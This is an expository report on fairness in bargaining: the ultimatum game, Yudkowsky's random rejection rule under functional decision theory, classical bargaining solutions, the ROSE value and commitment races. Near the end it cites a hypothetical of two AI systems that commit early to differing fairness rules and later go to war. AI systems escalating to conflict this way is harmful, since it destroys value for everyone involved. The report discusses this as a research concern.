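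Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argues that the problem is severe. He considers three procedures, including the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over having no deal. A liar who knows everyone's preferences can make the Nash solution choose any option that both players prefer to no deal, by claiming to value every other option no more than no deal. If both players do this, they usually end up with no deal. *Lying in negotiations*, a later post, extends the claim to all bargaining solutions.

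In the ultimatum game, both players can see how much money is at stake, but neither can directly see what the other sincerely thinks is fair. Yudkowsky treats lying about a fair share as equivalent to lying about values. Suppose two players always settled on the midpoint between the shares they claimed for the responder. They would never waste money, but the responder could gain 50 cents for every dollar it added to its claim.

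The proof doesn't apply to methods that give up Pareto-optimality. Armstrong gives the example of flipping a coin and letting the winner decide the outcome, which leaves nobody with a reason to lie. Yudkowsky wanted to give up as little Pareto-optimality as possible while keeping the incentives stable.

### How the idea developed

In 2013, Yudkowsky described an early version without randomness in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example is a prisoner's dilemma played for four rounds by agents who know each other's source code. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. An opponent might insist on defecting in one round while the other player cooperates in all four, which would give the opponent 14 points and the other player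 9. Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent should refuse, because otherwise everyone who can read its code will demand the same.

But he also saw room for compromise. Suppose the first player thinks 12 points each is fair, and the second sincerely thinks it should get 13 and the first 11. The first player can agree to take 10 and leave the second 11. Both get less than 12, so the second player gains nothing from its different idea of fairness, but both still do better than the 8 points they would get by defecting. Each player can prepare a series of such concessions, in which every step that is less fair to itself also leaves the opponent with less.

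This method needs outcomes that are worse for both players than the fair one but better than no deal. Accepted offers in the ultimatum game can't provide them, since whatever the responder gives up goes to the proposer. The random rejection rule can provide them on average. Under this rule, an offer of $4 gives the players average payoffs that no single division of the $10 could produce.

One commenter on the 2013 post proposed almost exactly this. In the four-round game, a player who thinks 12 each is fair could accept the opponent's preferred split of 11 and 13 with 80% probability, and otherwise both would defect. The opponent would then average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get from the fair deal. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* credits this comment but notes that it left out the small extra margin that would give the opponent a reason to prefer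 the fair deal. A reply in the same thread added that margin by suggesting that the opponent could get slightly less than its fair payoff.

Armstrong offered another variant in the comments, in which each player receives what the *other* thinks is fair for it. If the responder thinks it deserves $6 and the proposer thinks $5 each is fair, the responder gets $5 and the proposer gets $4. A player's claim affects only its opponent's payoff, so neither player can gain by exaggerating. Armstrong's variant wastes less than Yudkowsky's concessions, but another commenter pointed out that it lets a player harm its opponent without lowering its own payoff. He imagined "pirates", agents who maximise their own payoff but prefer whichever option is worse for the other player when two options pay them equally. A pirate would exaggerate its claim under Armstrong's variant, but even a tiny penalty for exaggeration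 would stop it.

In *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, another researcher at the institute, turned the 2013 principle into a formal procedure. Each player has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure chooses an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in every player's fair set.

This would fail if the fair sets had no outcome in common. Garrabrant rules that out with two requirements. Each player must have a response that prevents it from being exploited, whatever the others do, and these responses must satisfy a continuity and convexity condition. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one combination of actions acceptable to everyone. A responder in the ultimatum game can meet the first requirement because, for any offer, it can keep the proposer from profiting by accepting with a low enough probability.

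In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players could get 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it should get 1.1 while the other gets 0.8. For each unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it requires the opponent to fall 0.1 below 0.8. Let *u* be the payoff each receives when both do this:

$$u = 0.8 - 0.1\,(1.1 - u), \quad\text{so}\quad u \approx 0.77$$

Both therefore lose about 0.23 by claiming too much, but they still get more than the zero that mutual defection would give them. The procedure takes the fair sets as given, just as the random rejection rule takes the $5 as given.

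Many readers know the rule from *planecrash*, a work of online fiction in which Yudkowsky has children learn the ultimatum game by dividing 12 jellychips. They learn to accept a 7:5 split with slightly less than 6/7 probability, so the child who proposed it gets slightly less than 6 jellychips on average. For an 8:4 split, the probability is a little further below 6/8. Yudkowsky stresses that a refusal is not revenge, since the proposer may have made an honest mistake.

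None of these versions includes the formal derivation that Yudkowsky said was missing in 2016. In 2024, a commenter under *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* was asked whether anyone had one, and recalled Yudkowsky calling it an open problem about a year earlier. A speaker quoted in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* similarly says that such analyses rely on theorems that ought to be provable someday, but that nobody yet has the framework to prove them.

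Rasmusen (2020) presents a related idea in conventional game theory. In his model, two players each choose how tough to be, and greater toughness always increases the risk that bargaining breaks down. The only equilibrium is an equal split, unless the players differ, for example in how much they dislike risk. The risk of breakdown is part of the game in Rasmusen's model, whereas an FDT responder creates it through its own policy.

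### Does it pay to claim more than a fair share?

Yudkowsky claims that, under the rule, a player can't gain by setting its fair share higher than others think it should be. Whether this is true depends on the opponent.

Suppose first that the proposer follows the rule and thinks $5 each is fair. If the responder also follows the rule but claims $6 as its fair share, the proposer can offer $5, and the responder will accept slightly less than 4/5 of the time and average about $4. If it claims $9, it will average about $1. If the responder instead refuses everything below its claim, the proposer can meet that claim just rarely enough that the responder averages less than $5. An honest responder would have received the full $5 in every case, so Yudkowsky's claim holds here.

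Suppose the proposer is a CDT agent that predicts the responder's policy and makes its best reply. If the responder treats $9 as its fair share, Yudkowsky's formula becomes (1/(10 − *q*))^1.01. The proposer then averages $1 by offering $9, about $0.98 by offering $5, and slightly less by offering $1. It therefore offers $9, as it would to a responder with a plain threshold of $9. A commenter under *Probabilistic Negotiation* also says that unfair demands work against a pure CDT agent, but that an ideal agent would make an offer that keeps the demander's average below $5.

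Suppose a responder doesn't know which kind of proposer it will meet. A fraction *m* of proposers make their best reply, and the rest follow one of the policies that Yudkowsky allows. A responder who refuses everything below $9 gets $9 from each proposer in the first group, while a responder with a threshold of $5 gets $5 from every proposer.

| How the other proposers treat a threshold of $9 | Responder's average from them | Demanding $9 pays if *m* exceeds |
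|---|---|---|
| Always offer $5 | $0 | 56% |
| Offer $9 half of the time, otherwise $1 | $4.50 | 11% |
| Offer $9 55% of the time, otherwise $1 | $4.95 | 1.2% |

The most accommodating of these policies barely deters anyone, because demanding $9 becomes profitable if just one proposer in fifty gives in completely. The policy also earns the proposer little against that demand, an average of 55 cents, since the proposer keeps only $1 when it grants the demand. A proposer who worries about attracting such demands would do better to offer $5 and accept the refusal. Refusing a demand of $6 gives up more, because granting it as often as the rule allows would earn the proposer about $3.33 on average.

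Yudkowsky also claims that a player can't gain by setting its fair share too low. A responder who would settle for $4 still gets $5 from a proposer who offers what it thinks fair, and $4 from one who makes its best reply, so it doesn't gain in either case. He adds that opponents have no incentive to underestimate a player's share. A proposer who decides that the responder deserves only $4 does get $4.99 instead of $5, but the loss is so small that it matters a good deal whether every responder follows the rule.

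### When some responders are too lenient

Yudkowsky gives an example in which most responders accept an offer of $3 with a probability of 70%. The proposer averages 0.7 × $7 = $4.90 from them, so offering $5 is better. But some responders are "doves" who accept $3 with a probability of 90%, which gives the proposer an average of $6.30. If the proposer can't tell the two apart and a fraction *s* are doves, offering $3 is better than offering $5 when

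$$6.30\,s + 4.90\,(1 - s) > 5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \tfrac{1}{14}$$

Once more than one responder in fourteen is a dove, proposers offer $3 to the stricter majority as well. This leaves the majority worse off even though their own policy is sound.

The stricter responders can compensate for the doves by refusing more often. If a fifth of responders are doves, the others have to accept a $3 offer less than about 67% of the time to make it a bad choice for the proposer, and if half are doves, less than about 53% of the time. Once doves make up more than about 79% of responders, even refusing every $3 offer isn't enough, because the doves' acceptances alone earn the proposer more than $5 on average.

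With the exponent 1.01, the formula makes a fair offer the proposer's best choice only if very few responders are lenient. If some responders accept every offer, $1 becomes the most tempting low offer. A larger exponent in the other responders' formula deters the proposer better, but it also wastes more money when a proposer honestly thinks that $4 is fair.

| Exponent | Probability of accepting $4 | Responder's average from a $4 offer | Offering $1 pays if the share of responders who accept everything exceeds |
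|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 83% | $3.33 | 0.7% |
| 1.1 | 82% | $3.27 | 6.7% |
| 1.5 | 76% | $3.04 | 24% |
| 2 | 69% | $2.78 | 36% |

Raising the exponent from 1.01 to 1.1 costs the responder only six cents when it meets an honest $4 offer, and lets the rule tolerate about nine times as many lenient responders. An exponent of 1.01 therefore suits a population in which nearly everyone follows the rule, or a proposer who can recognise each responder's policy. In the second case, the proposer offers $1 to those who accept everything and $5 to everyone else. A comment on the 2013 post had already made the general point that the penalty must be steep enough to outweigh what the proposer could gain from a few exploitable agents.

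### Second offers and changes of mind

The rule also works only if a refusal is final. Several commenters under *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* consider a proposer who can make another offer after a refusal. If the responder treats each offer separately, the proposer should start at $1 and add a dollar after each refusal. It offers $5 only after four refusals in a row, and on average it keeps about $8.33.

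Even if the responder refuses any later offer that is less than fair, the proposer can still gain by starting low. It can offer $1 first, which the responder accepts 55% of the time, and then offer $5 if the responder refuses. The proposer then keeps about $7.21 on average. The post suggests always refusing the first offer from such a proposer, explaining the rule, and warning that the next refusal will be final. One commenter objects that a proposer may have a legitimate reason to improve an offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth. The responder can't always tell this apart from a bargaining tactic.

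A similar difficulty arises if players revise their idea of a fair share. In *planecrash*, the children reject fewer offers as they keep playing, because they gradually come to agree on what is fair. A commenter objects that anyone who revises their fair share after repeated rejections may become exploitable again. Suppose a proposer who has always offered $5 decides after four refusals that the responder's fair share is $7. A responder who knows this can refuse four offers of $5, losing $20, and then collect an extra $2 in every later game. The responder comes out ahead if there are more than ten later games.

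The post's author replies that the passage describes human children playing with other human children, who may be learning how much effort a task takes different people. He thinks adults bargaining with aliens probably shouldn't revise their fair shares at all, and certainly not towards anything asymmetric. His reply suggests a workable distinction. Evidence that a task was hard can justify a larger share, but a refusal need not, because a stubborn player loses little by refusing if it expects many more games. Players who never revise, though, will keep losing money for as long as they disagree. The objector accepts that these losses are small in the ultimatum game over a reasonable range of fair shares, but fears that in more complicated bargains they could be almost as large as those from never giving in.

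## Which split counts as fair, and what does disagreement cost?

FDT gives a responder a way to protect its fair share, but it does not determine how large that share is. The random rejection rule works the same way whether the responder considers $3, $5 or $7 its fair share. Yudkowsky grants that the notion of fairness looks arbitrary, since he cannot derive it from any principle of decision theory. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, he assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and hoped that knowing how agents should use one might later help to find it.

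An "even" split of utility has no fixed meaning, because doubling all the numbers in an agent's utility function leaves its preferences unchanged. If two players are splitting $10 and each dollar counts as 1 for both, equal gains in utility mean $5 each. If each dollar counts as 2 for the proposer, equal gains require the responder to get $6.67, although neither player's preferences have changed.

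From here on, the proposer can offer any amount from $0 to $10 unless stated otherwise.

### Focal points

One answer is a Schelling point, or focal point. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can often coordinate on an option because it stands out. Suppose two people must each write down a division of $10 without talking, and get the money only if their divisions match. Both will probably write $5 each because it's the obvious choice, though a $6 and $4 split would pay just as well if both wrote it. A focal point could also help two FDT agents who have nine possible divisions and no other reason to prefer one.

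Yudkowsky thinks that under random rejection, a player gains nothing by setting its fair share above or below what others expect. His 2013 post calls the shared standard of fairness a "Galactic Schelling Point". This lack of incentive to deviate explains why agents would keep to a standard they already share, but not which standard it would be. If everyone thought the responder deserved $7, no player would gain by choosing a different figure.

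Which split stands out also depends on how the players describe the problem. Suppose they divide 100 chips, which the proposer can cash for 15 cents each and the responder for 5 cents each. Giving each player 50 chips is an obvious split, but so is giving the proposer 25 and the responder 75, which pays each of them $3.75.

### Three solutions from bargaining theory

Bargaining theory selects a split by explicit conditions rather than by what stands out. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the main solutions. Here *u*ₚ is the proposer's utility and *u*ᵣ is the responder's, and both are zero if there is no deal.

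The **Nash bargaining solution** is the offer that maximises the product of the two gains:

$$\max_q\; u_P(10 - q)\cdot u_R(q)$$

John Nash proved that only this solution meets four conditions. Neither player could get more without the other getting less, players in identical positions are treated alike, and the result does not depend on the scale of either utility function. The fourth condition, contraction independence, is that removing options the players would not have chosen should not change the outcome they agree on.

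The **Kalai–Smorodinsky solution** drops contraction independence. It gives each player the same fraction of its ideal payoff, which is the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal:

$$\frac{u_P(10 - q)}{u_P(10)} = \frac{u_R(q)}{u_R(10)}$$

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's distinctive condition is monotonicity, which requires that new options never hurt a player if they leave the opponent's ideal payoff unchanged. The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose two players can choose between outcomes worth (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), or lotteries between them. Both solutions give each player 0.75. If an outcome worth (1, 0.7) becomes available, the Nash solution moves there and the second player loses 0.05, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rises to about 0.77 each.

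The **Shapley value** gives each player their average contribution over every order in which the players could join. The first player to join contributes $0 and the second contributes the full $10. Each player is second in half of the orders, so each gets (0 + 10)/2 = $5. The value's distinctive condition is additivity, which means that when players take part in two unconnected games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each.

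If both utilities are linear in money, all three solutions give each player $5. The product (10 − *q*)*q* is largest when *q* is $5, and (10 − *q*)/10 equals *q*/10 only when *q* is $5.

### A responder who dislikes risk

Now let the responder value a sum of money at its square root, while the proposer still values every dollar equally.

- For the Nash solution, the product (10 − *q*)√*q* is largest when 10 − *q* = 2*q*, so the responder gets $3.33.
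- For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, (10 − *q*)/10 must equal √(*q*/10), so the responder gets $3.82.
- The Shapley value of the money is still $5, because it counts dollars and ignores what they are worth to each player.

Kıbrıs works through the same case as a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, where the Nash solution is 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is 0.38. If offers must be whole dollars from $1 to $9 and the players cannot use lotteries, the Nash solution is $3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is exactly $4.

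Removing options that neither player would choose also affects the two solutions differently. If a rule prohibits offers above $5, the Nash solution stays at $3.33, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls from $3.82 to $2.68 because the cap lowers the responder's ideal payoff but not the proposer's.

The Shapley value can also be applied to utilities if there is an exchange rate between them. One natural choice is the rate at which the players could trade utility at the agreement. When the responder gets $3.33, giving them one more unit of utility would cost the proposer about $3.65. The responder's 1.83 units are worth $6.67 at that rate, which equals the proposer's $6.67 in cash. Splitting utility equally at this rate therefore gives the Nash solution again, and the $5 split results from applying the Shapley value to money instead of utility.

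The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give a player less the more it dislikes risk. Whether that is a flaw depends on how the solutions are used. Nash offered his as a prediction, and a player who fears a breakdown may well accept less. Other theorists use the solutions to advise an arbitrator, who would need some reason to give the responder $1.67 less for being cautious. The prediction is supported partly by a game in which the players take turns making offers, where the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. That result does not carry over to the ultimatum game, which allows only one offer.

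### The price of disagreeing

Suppose the responder follows the random rejection rule with $5 as its fair share, and the proposer sincerely follows another solution and won't switch. The table uses Yudkowsky's exponent of 1.01, and its figures are original to this report.

| Responder's fair share | Proposer's offer | Probability of acceptance | Money lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $3.82 (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 81% | $1.93 |
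| $5 | $3.33 (Nash) | 75% | $2.52 |
| $3.82 | $3.33 (Nash) | 93% | $0.74 |

The players who disagree about whether to count money or utility lose about a fifth to a quarter of the sum. Two players who both count utility but use different solutions lose much less. For a fair share *f* and an offer *q*, the fraction lost is roughly (*f* − *q*)/(10 − *q*).

The responder loses more than these averages suggest. To it, an 81% chance of $3.82 is worth the same as a sure $2.49, and a 75% chance of $3.33 is worth the same as a sure $1.86. The proposer loses only about a cent, but that is enough to make a proposer who wants only money offer $5. The waste arises if the proposer regards $5 as an inflated claim and fears that meeting it would encourage more such claims.

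### Bargaining over the solution itself

Players have a motive to prefer the solution that gives them more. Nalebuff (2019) recalls negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own. The larger company's buying power could save $5 million on ingredients. The two sides could measure a fair split by what each gained or by what each gave up relative to its ideal outcome. When the two measures give different results, he writes, each side picks the one that favours it. He makes the same point about the conditions behind Nash's solution and its rivals.

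The economist Eric van Damme proposed a procedure for this situation, which Kıbrıs describes. Each player names a solution. If the solutions conflict, the procedure removes every outcome that would give a player more than it asked for, and the players apply their solutions to what remains. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both players to name Nash's solution.

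Suppose the proposer names the Nash solution and the cautious responder names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The proposer asks for $6.67 in every round, because the Nash solution stays the same as other options are removed (contraction independence). The responder's claim depends on its ideal payoff, which shrinks each round, so it asks for $3.82, then $3.56, $3.44 and $3.39, approaching $3.33.

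But van Damme's procedure does not help a responder who insists on half of the money. The responder asks for $5 and the proposer asks for $6.67. Cutting off larger payoffs leaves both claims available, so neither player changes its claim. The players would also have to agree to use the procedure, and a responder who expects to get $3.33 from it has little reason to agree.

In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks instead which outcome a society can most easily sustain as a norm when its members can impose other outcomes at some cost. Depending on the assumptions about those costs, the answer is the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money, or something else. This may explain why communities have different norms, but it doesn't give two agents from different communities a common answer.

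*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) raises the same concern about AI systems that developers train separately before the systems interact. It finds that disagreement over principles is an important obstacle in asymmetric bargaining problems but does not arise in purely cooperative games. The ultimatum game with linear utilities is an easier case because the usual principles all lead to $5.

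### The ROSE value and the problem of threats

Many bargaining solutions reward a player for making disagreement worse for its opponent. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains how this happens under the coco-value, the combination of a team game and an advantage game described earlier. Each player chooses what it will do if talks fail, and the players then split the gain from agreeing equally. Suppose the responder acquires a button that is free to press and makes the proposer lose $6. If talks fail, the proposer now ends up with −$6 and the responder with $0. Agreement gives them $10 in total, which is $16 more than they would have together if talks failed, so each gets $8 above its fallback. The proposer therefore keeps $2 and the responder gets $8, which gives every responder a reason to acquire such a button.

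The ROSE value, a proposal from 2022, aims to remove this reward. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. One player has the initiative and commits to a policy. It assumes that the other will reply in whatever way is best for itself.
2. The first player pays the second just enough to choose the reply that produces the largest total instead. It can extract that total minus what the second could have got from its selfish reply. It chooses the policy that makes this difference as large as possible.
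3. The second player gets the rest of the largest total that the two could produce together.
4. The players repeat the calculation with the initiative reversed, and each receives the average of its two results.

If *S*ₚ and *S*ᵣ are the amounts that the proposer and the responder can extract with the initiative, the responder's ROSE value in the ultimatum game is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}(S_R - S_P)$$

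With whole-dollar offers from $1 to $9, a proposer with the initiative offers $1 and keeps $9, while a responder with the initiative gets $9 by refusing any lower offer. The ROSE value is $5 each, the average of these two splits, which arise when one player follows FDT and the other only reacts.

Pressing the button no longer helps, because the total and the proposer's payoff from a selfish reply each fall by $6. The difference between them, which the responder can extract, stays at $9.

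A second method gives the same result. Suppose each player thinks the fair outcome is the one in which it has the initiative, and uses random rejection to keep the other from averaging more than $1. Both then average $1. If they treat this as their fallback and split the remaining $8 equally, each gets $5.

The equal split depends on letting the responder choose a policy. If the responder had to give the same answer to every offer, it could extract only $1, and the ROSE value would be $9 for the proposer and $1 for the responder. So a CDT player could reasonably object that the calculation assumes the ability in dispute.

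For players without a common currency, the method uses the local exchange rate between their utilities and looks for a split that leaves both equally far below their ideal payoffs. With the cautious responder, this condition is

$$q = 2\sqrt{q}\,\big(\sqrt{10} - \sqrt{q}\big), \quad\text{so}\quad q = \tfrac{40}{9} \approx \$4.44$$

A responder who holds to $5 would accept $4.44 about 90% of the time.

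The ROSE value resists threats to hurt the opponent whatever the opponent does, but a threat to punish only some replies can still benefit the player who makes it. The size of the benefit depends on what that player stands to gain, not on how badly it can hurt the other. Refusing low offers is a threat of this kind, and it is why the responder can extract $9. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE points, so the players still have to bargain over them. The case for the ROSE value rests on its attractive properties, and the value has not been derived from FDT.

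### Roles, effort and fallbacks

The three classical solutions depend only on the available payoffs and what happens without a deal, so moving first doesn't entitle the proposer to more unless it changes those. A weighted version of the Nash solution allows for unequal "bargaining power". With linear utilities, a responder whose power is *p*, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets 10*p* dollars. The weakness of this version is that it can produce any division, so someone still has to find *p*. Between two FDT agents, moving first is poor evidence of greater power, because each can claim $9 by the same reasoning.

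Counting the players can be just as contentious. If the responder is a couple who must both approve the offer, the Shapley value treats them as two of three indispensable players, so each of the three gets $3.33 and the couple gets $6.67 in total. A player could therefore gain by presenting itself as several players who must all agree.

Effort provides a better reason for an unequal split. In the 2013 post, Yudkowsky counts the other side's costs and outside opportunities when he checks that an unfair deal leaves that side worse off than fair cooperation would. Which split is fair to begin with can also depend on whether the players count costs that one of them has already paid. Take a version of the holdup game in which effort costing the responder $6 raises the sum from $10 to $20. If the players split only the money in front of them, the responder gets $10 and nets $4, less than the $5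 available without the effort, so the responder has no reason to make it and the sum stays at $10. If they first repay the $6 and then divide the other $14 equally, the responder gets $13 and nets $7, and the proposer also gets $7. Both do better than $5. An agent that chooses whole policies can take this into account even after the responder has made the effort, because its policy affects whether such efforts are worth making.

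The fair split also changes when one side has a better fallback than the other. In the car sale, where the seller values the car at $5,000 and the buyer at $8,000, splitting the gain equally means a price of $6,500. If another buyer offers the seller $6,000, only $2,000 of the gain depends on this sale, and splitting that equally raises the price to $7,000. Similarly, if refusing pays the responder $4, all four solutions give it $7.

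They no longer agree if the responder is fined $5 for refusing. The table gives the responder's share in each situation, and its last row is original to this report.

| Situation | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Shapley (money) | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both utilities linear | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Responder's utility is the square root | $3.33 | $3.82 | $5 | $4.44 |
| Refusing pays the responder $4 | $7 | $7 | $7 | $7 |
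| Refusing costs the responder $5 | $2.50 | $4 | $2.50 | $5 |

Under ROSE, a player's fallback matters only because it limits how much the other player can demand. The proposer could already ask for all $10, so the fine changes nothing. The Nash and Shapley solutions give the proposer a larger share when the responder has more to lose from disagreement. That may be acceptable if the fine just happens to exist, as another buyer for the car might. But if the proposer arranged the fine, a responder who settles for $2.50 gives future proposers a reason to do the same.

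### Claims about utility that nobody can check

Solutions based on utility give players a reason to misrepresent what they want. This is an instance of the problem behind Armstrong's proof. In the car sale, a seller who persuades the buyer that the car is worth $6,000 to her raises the midpoint price by $500. In the ultimatum game, everyone knows that both players prefer more money, but the responder can hide its dislike of risk. By claiming that its utility is linear, it raises its share under the Nash solution from $3.33 to $5.

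Kıbrıs reports a general result by Crawford and Varian that, under the Nash solution, each player does best to claim as little risk aversion as possible, whatever the other claims. When the players are dividing a single good, these claims lead to an equal split. So even players who agree to use the Nash solution may end up with $5 each if neither can check the other's claims.

Agents that can read each other's algorithms may be able to check each other's utility functions, in which case the cautious responder gets $3.33 again. Such a responder would do better to have an agent whose utility really is linear in money bargain for it. The proposer could bargain with that agent as it would with any other, or treat it as a device for getting more money. Which it should do depends on how it treats choices its opponent made before the game began.

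## Who gains by committing first?

Once an offer of $1 has arrived, a CDT responder accepts it because accepting is its best remaining option. It can do better by binding itself in advance to refuse such an offer. Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by reducing its own freedom of choice, provided that the other side learns of it. Chlaß and Miettinen tested such commitments in the laboratory and also worked out what the idea implies for selfish players of the ultimatum game.

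### A contract for the responder

Suppose only the responder can bind itself. It signs a contract to refuse anything below $9 and shows the contract to the proposer. The proposer can now get at most $1, so it offers $9. This reverses the usual subgame-perfect split, although both players follow CDT. Chlaß and Miettinen observe that a responder choosing its commitment has the same incentives as a proposer choosing an offer in the ordinary game. They refer to Miettinen and Perea (2015) for a detailed argument based on the players' beliefs about each other.

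A player who makes a commitment can take only what the two players gain by agreeing. In Chlaß and Miettinen's version, the players divide €12, but the proposer gets €2 if they fail to agree. The responder commits to demanding €10, because the proposer would refuse any split that left it less than €2.

The penalty for breaking the contract must also be large enough. Suppose the responder forfeits $3 if it accepts less than $9. The proposer offers $4, and the responder accepts because it still keeps $1 after the penalty. This is the same $1 it would have had without a contract. If the responder instead forfeited $3 for accepting less than $3, it would lose $1 by accepting an offer of $2. The proposer would have to offer $3, and the responder would keep all of it. To make the responder reject every offer below $9, the penalty has to exceed $8.

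A proposer facing a CDT responder has no use for such a contract, since it can already keep $9.

### When both players can commit

Now suppose both players commit at the same time. The proposer fixes the least it will keep and the responder fixes the least it will accept. They then see each other's commitments and play the game. If the two demands add up to more than $10, both players get nothing. If they add up to less, the proposer keeps the difference.

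Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly $10 is an equilibrium. If the proposer demands $6 and the responder demands $4, for example, either player would lose the deal by demanding more and would gain nothing by demanding less. The same is true of the other eight divisions, so all nine remain possible when both sides commit.

Chlaß and Miettinen narrow this down by considering what the proposer risks. Suppose the proposer expects the responder to commit to demanding $5 with probability 90% and $6 with probability 10%. If the proposer commits to keeping $5, it averages $4.50. If it doesn't commit, it can offer whatever the responder demands and average $4.90, since it keeps $5 nine times in ten and $4 otherwise. Committing is never the better choice, whatever the proposer believes about the responder, and any doubt of this kind makes it worse. The proposer therefore doesn't commit, and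 a responder who foresees this commits to demanding $9.

This argument holds the responder's commitment fixed while the proposer compares its options, as CDT does. An FDT proposer would compare them differently if the responder could predict its choice. The responder commits to demanding $9 only because it expects the proposer not to commit. If it foresaw the proposer committing to keep $5, it would do best to commit to demanding $5. A little uncertainty therefore favours the responder when both players follow CDT, but the argument doesn't show who gains when players predict each other's commitments.

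### Does an FDT player need a contract?

A CDT responder needs the contract because it would otherwise accept an offer of $1. An FDT responder would refuse without a contract if its policy required it, which is why people say that FDT needs no commitment device.

Parfit imagined a similar agent in 1984. In a world where everyone can read everyone else's character, one person makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He announces that he won't cooperate unless he gets the largest share, and people who never act against their own interests give it to him. Parfit's remedy is to become someone who always ignores threats, since nobody gains by threatening such a person. A defender of CDT can accept this and still call the refusal irrational. *On Functional Decision Theory* calls it standard lore in decision theory that being irrational is sometimes better for the agent, and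 gives blackmail as an example.

One advantage of a contract over a policy is that the responder can show it to people. But a commenter on a post about commitment races points out that the opponent can refuse to look. In Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver is wearing a blindfold. The post's author replies that putting on a blindfold is much like a commitment. The blindfolded driver has to act on what he believed beforehand, and the other driver can still see the blindfold.

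DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk who co-wrote the 2024 paper on renegotiating programs, argues that competition favours agents whom others treat better after observing them. That doesn't show that it favours an agent who sticks to a policy that would have helped if anyone had observed it in time. An FDT agent that keeps its threshold of $9 against a proposer who never predicted anything loses money by rejecting lower offers, even though its threshold had no influence on them. A careful FDT agent would avoid this mistake, but only if it could tell which opponents had predicted it.

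### The commitment race

If committing early is profitable, each player will want to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can go wrong between "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore history, including whether an opponent created their predicament on purpose. A CDT responder offered $1 chooses this way.

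Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they themselves yield to any threat they believe. Usually the stakes are low enough for reputation to restrain them, since a child who hands over lunch money today can expect the bully to return tomorrow. When the stakes are high or reputation matters little, the agent that commits first can largely control what the other does.

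"First" here means first in logical time, which can differ from calendar order. Suppose a responder settled its threshold last year, after working out that the proposers it would meet offer everyone $1. A programmer writes the proposer today without thinking about responders. Writers on the subject say that the proposer came first in logical time, because its policy did not depend on the responder's decision, which did depend on that policy.

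Thinking longer about an opponent can therefore weaken a player's position:

1. At the start, the responder knows nothing about the proposer's policy. It could bind itself now to refuse anything below $9. A selfish proposer who worked this out later would offer $9.
2. The responder decides to think a little longer, and discovers that the proposer offers $1 to everyone, whatever their thresholds.
3. Refusing now earns the responder nothing and accepting earns it $1, so it accepts.
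4. A proposer who expects responders to reason like this has a motive to adopt that policy before studying them.

The responder would have done better to stop at the first step. Kokotajlo concludes that each agent is under pressure to commit while it still knows little, even though both would gain by learning more first. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to grab a growing pot. Both do well if they wait, but each wants to grab the pot just before the other does.

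If both agents commit before looking, both can end up with nothing. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and go to war over the difference.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the cautious responder from the previous section, whose whole-dollar share was $3 under the first solution and $4 under the second. If the proposer has bound itself never to offer more than $3 and the responder has bound itself never to accept less than $4, they lose the whole $10 although they disagree by only $1. If the responder instead applied the random rejection rule with the same fair share of $4, it would accept $3 about 86% of the time, and the average loss would be $1.44.

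FDT doesn't obviously escape the race to commit first. Kokotajlo says that updateless agents have made a great many commitments at once, and the same is true of an agent that judges its policies by an earlier set of beliefs, so it matters when the agent fixed those beliefs. One commenter thinks this isn't a problem because the agent needn't plan ahead. When it receives a demand, it can ask what it would have committed to if it had thought about the situation beforehand with its present intelligence.

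Kokotajlo replies that he doesn't know how to spell out that hypothetical, because the agent's present intelligence includes everything it has learned since, even the fact that it now faces this demand. The hypothetical has to leave out some of that knowledge, or the agent will give in. He has seen several ways of choosing what to leave out, and none of them worked. This seems to me the weakest point in the claim that FDT can do without a commitment device.

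### Yudkowsky's reply and the objections to it

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that commitment races occur only between agents who act foolishly when an opponent looks committed. He would use the proposer's version of random rejection, so an unfair demand would gain nothing, no matter how early the opponent had committed to it. He also distrusts any theory in which the player who thinks less gets $9.

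Kokotajlo largely agreed. A player who reasons like this isn't a consequentialist in his sense, so his warning doesn't apply to it. But the accounts of rationality that experts would offer today (CDT, EDT and Nash equilibrium) are all consequentialist in that sense. He worried that developers might build AI systems on these accounts, or that the systems might absorb them early on.

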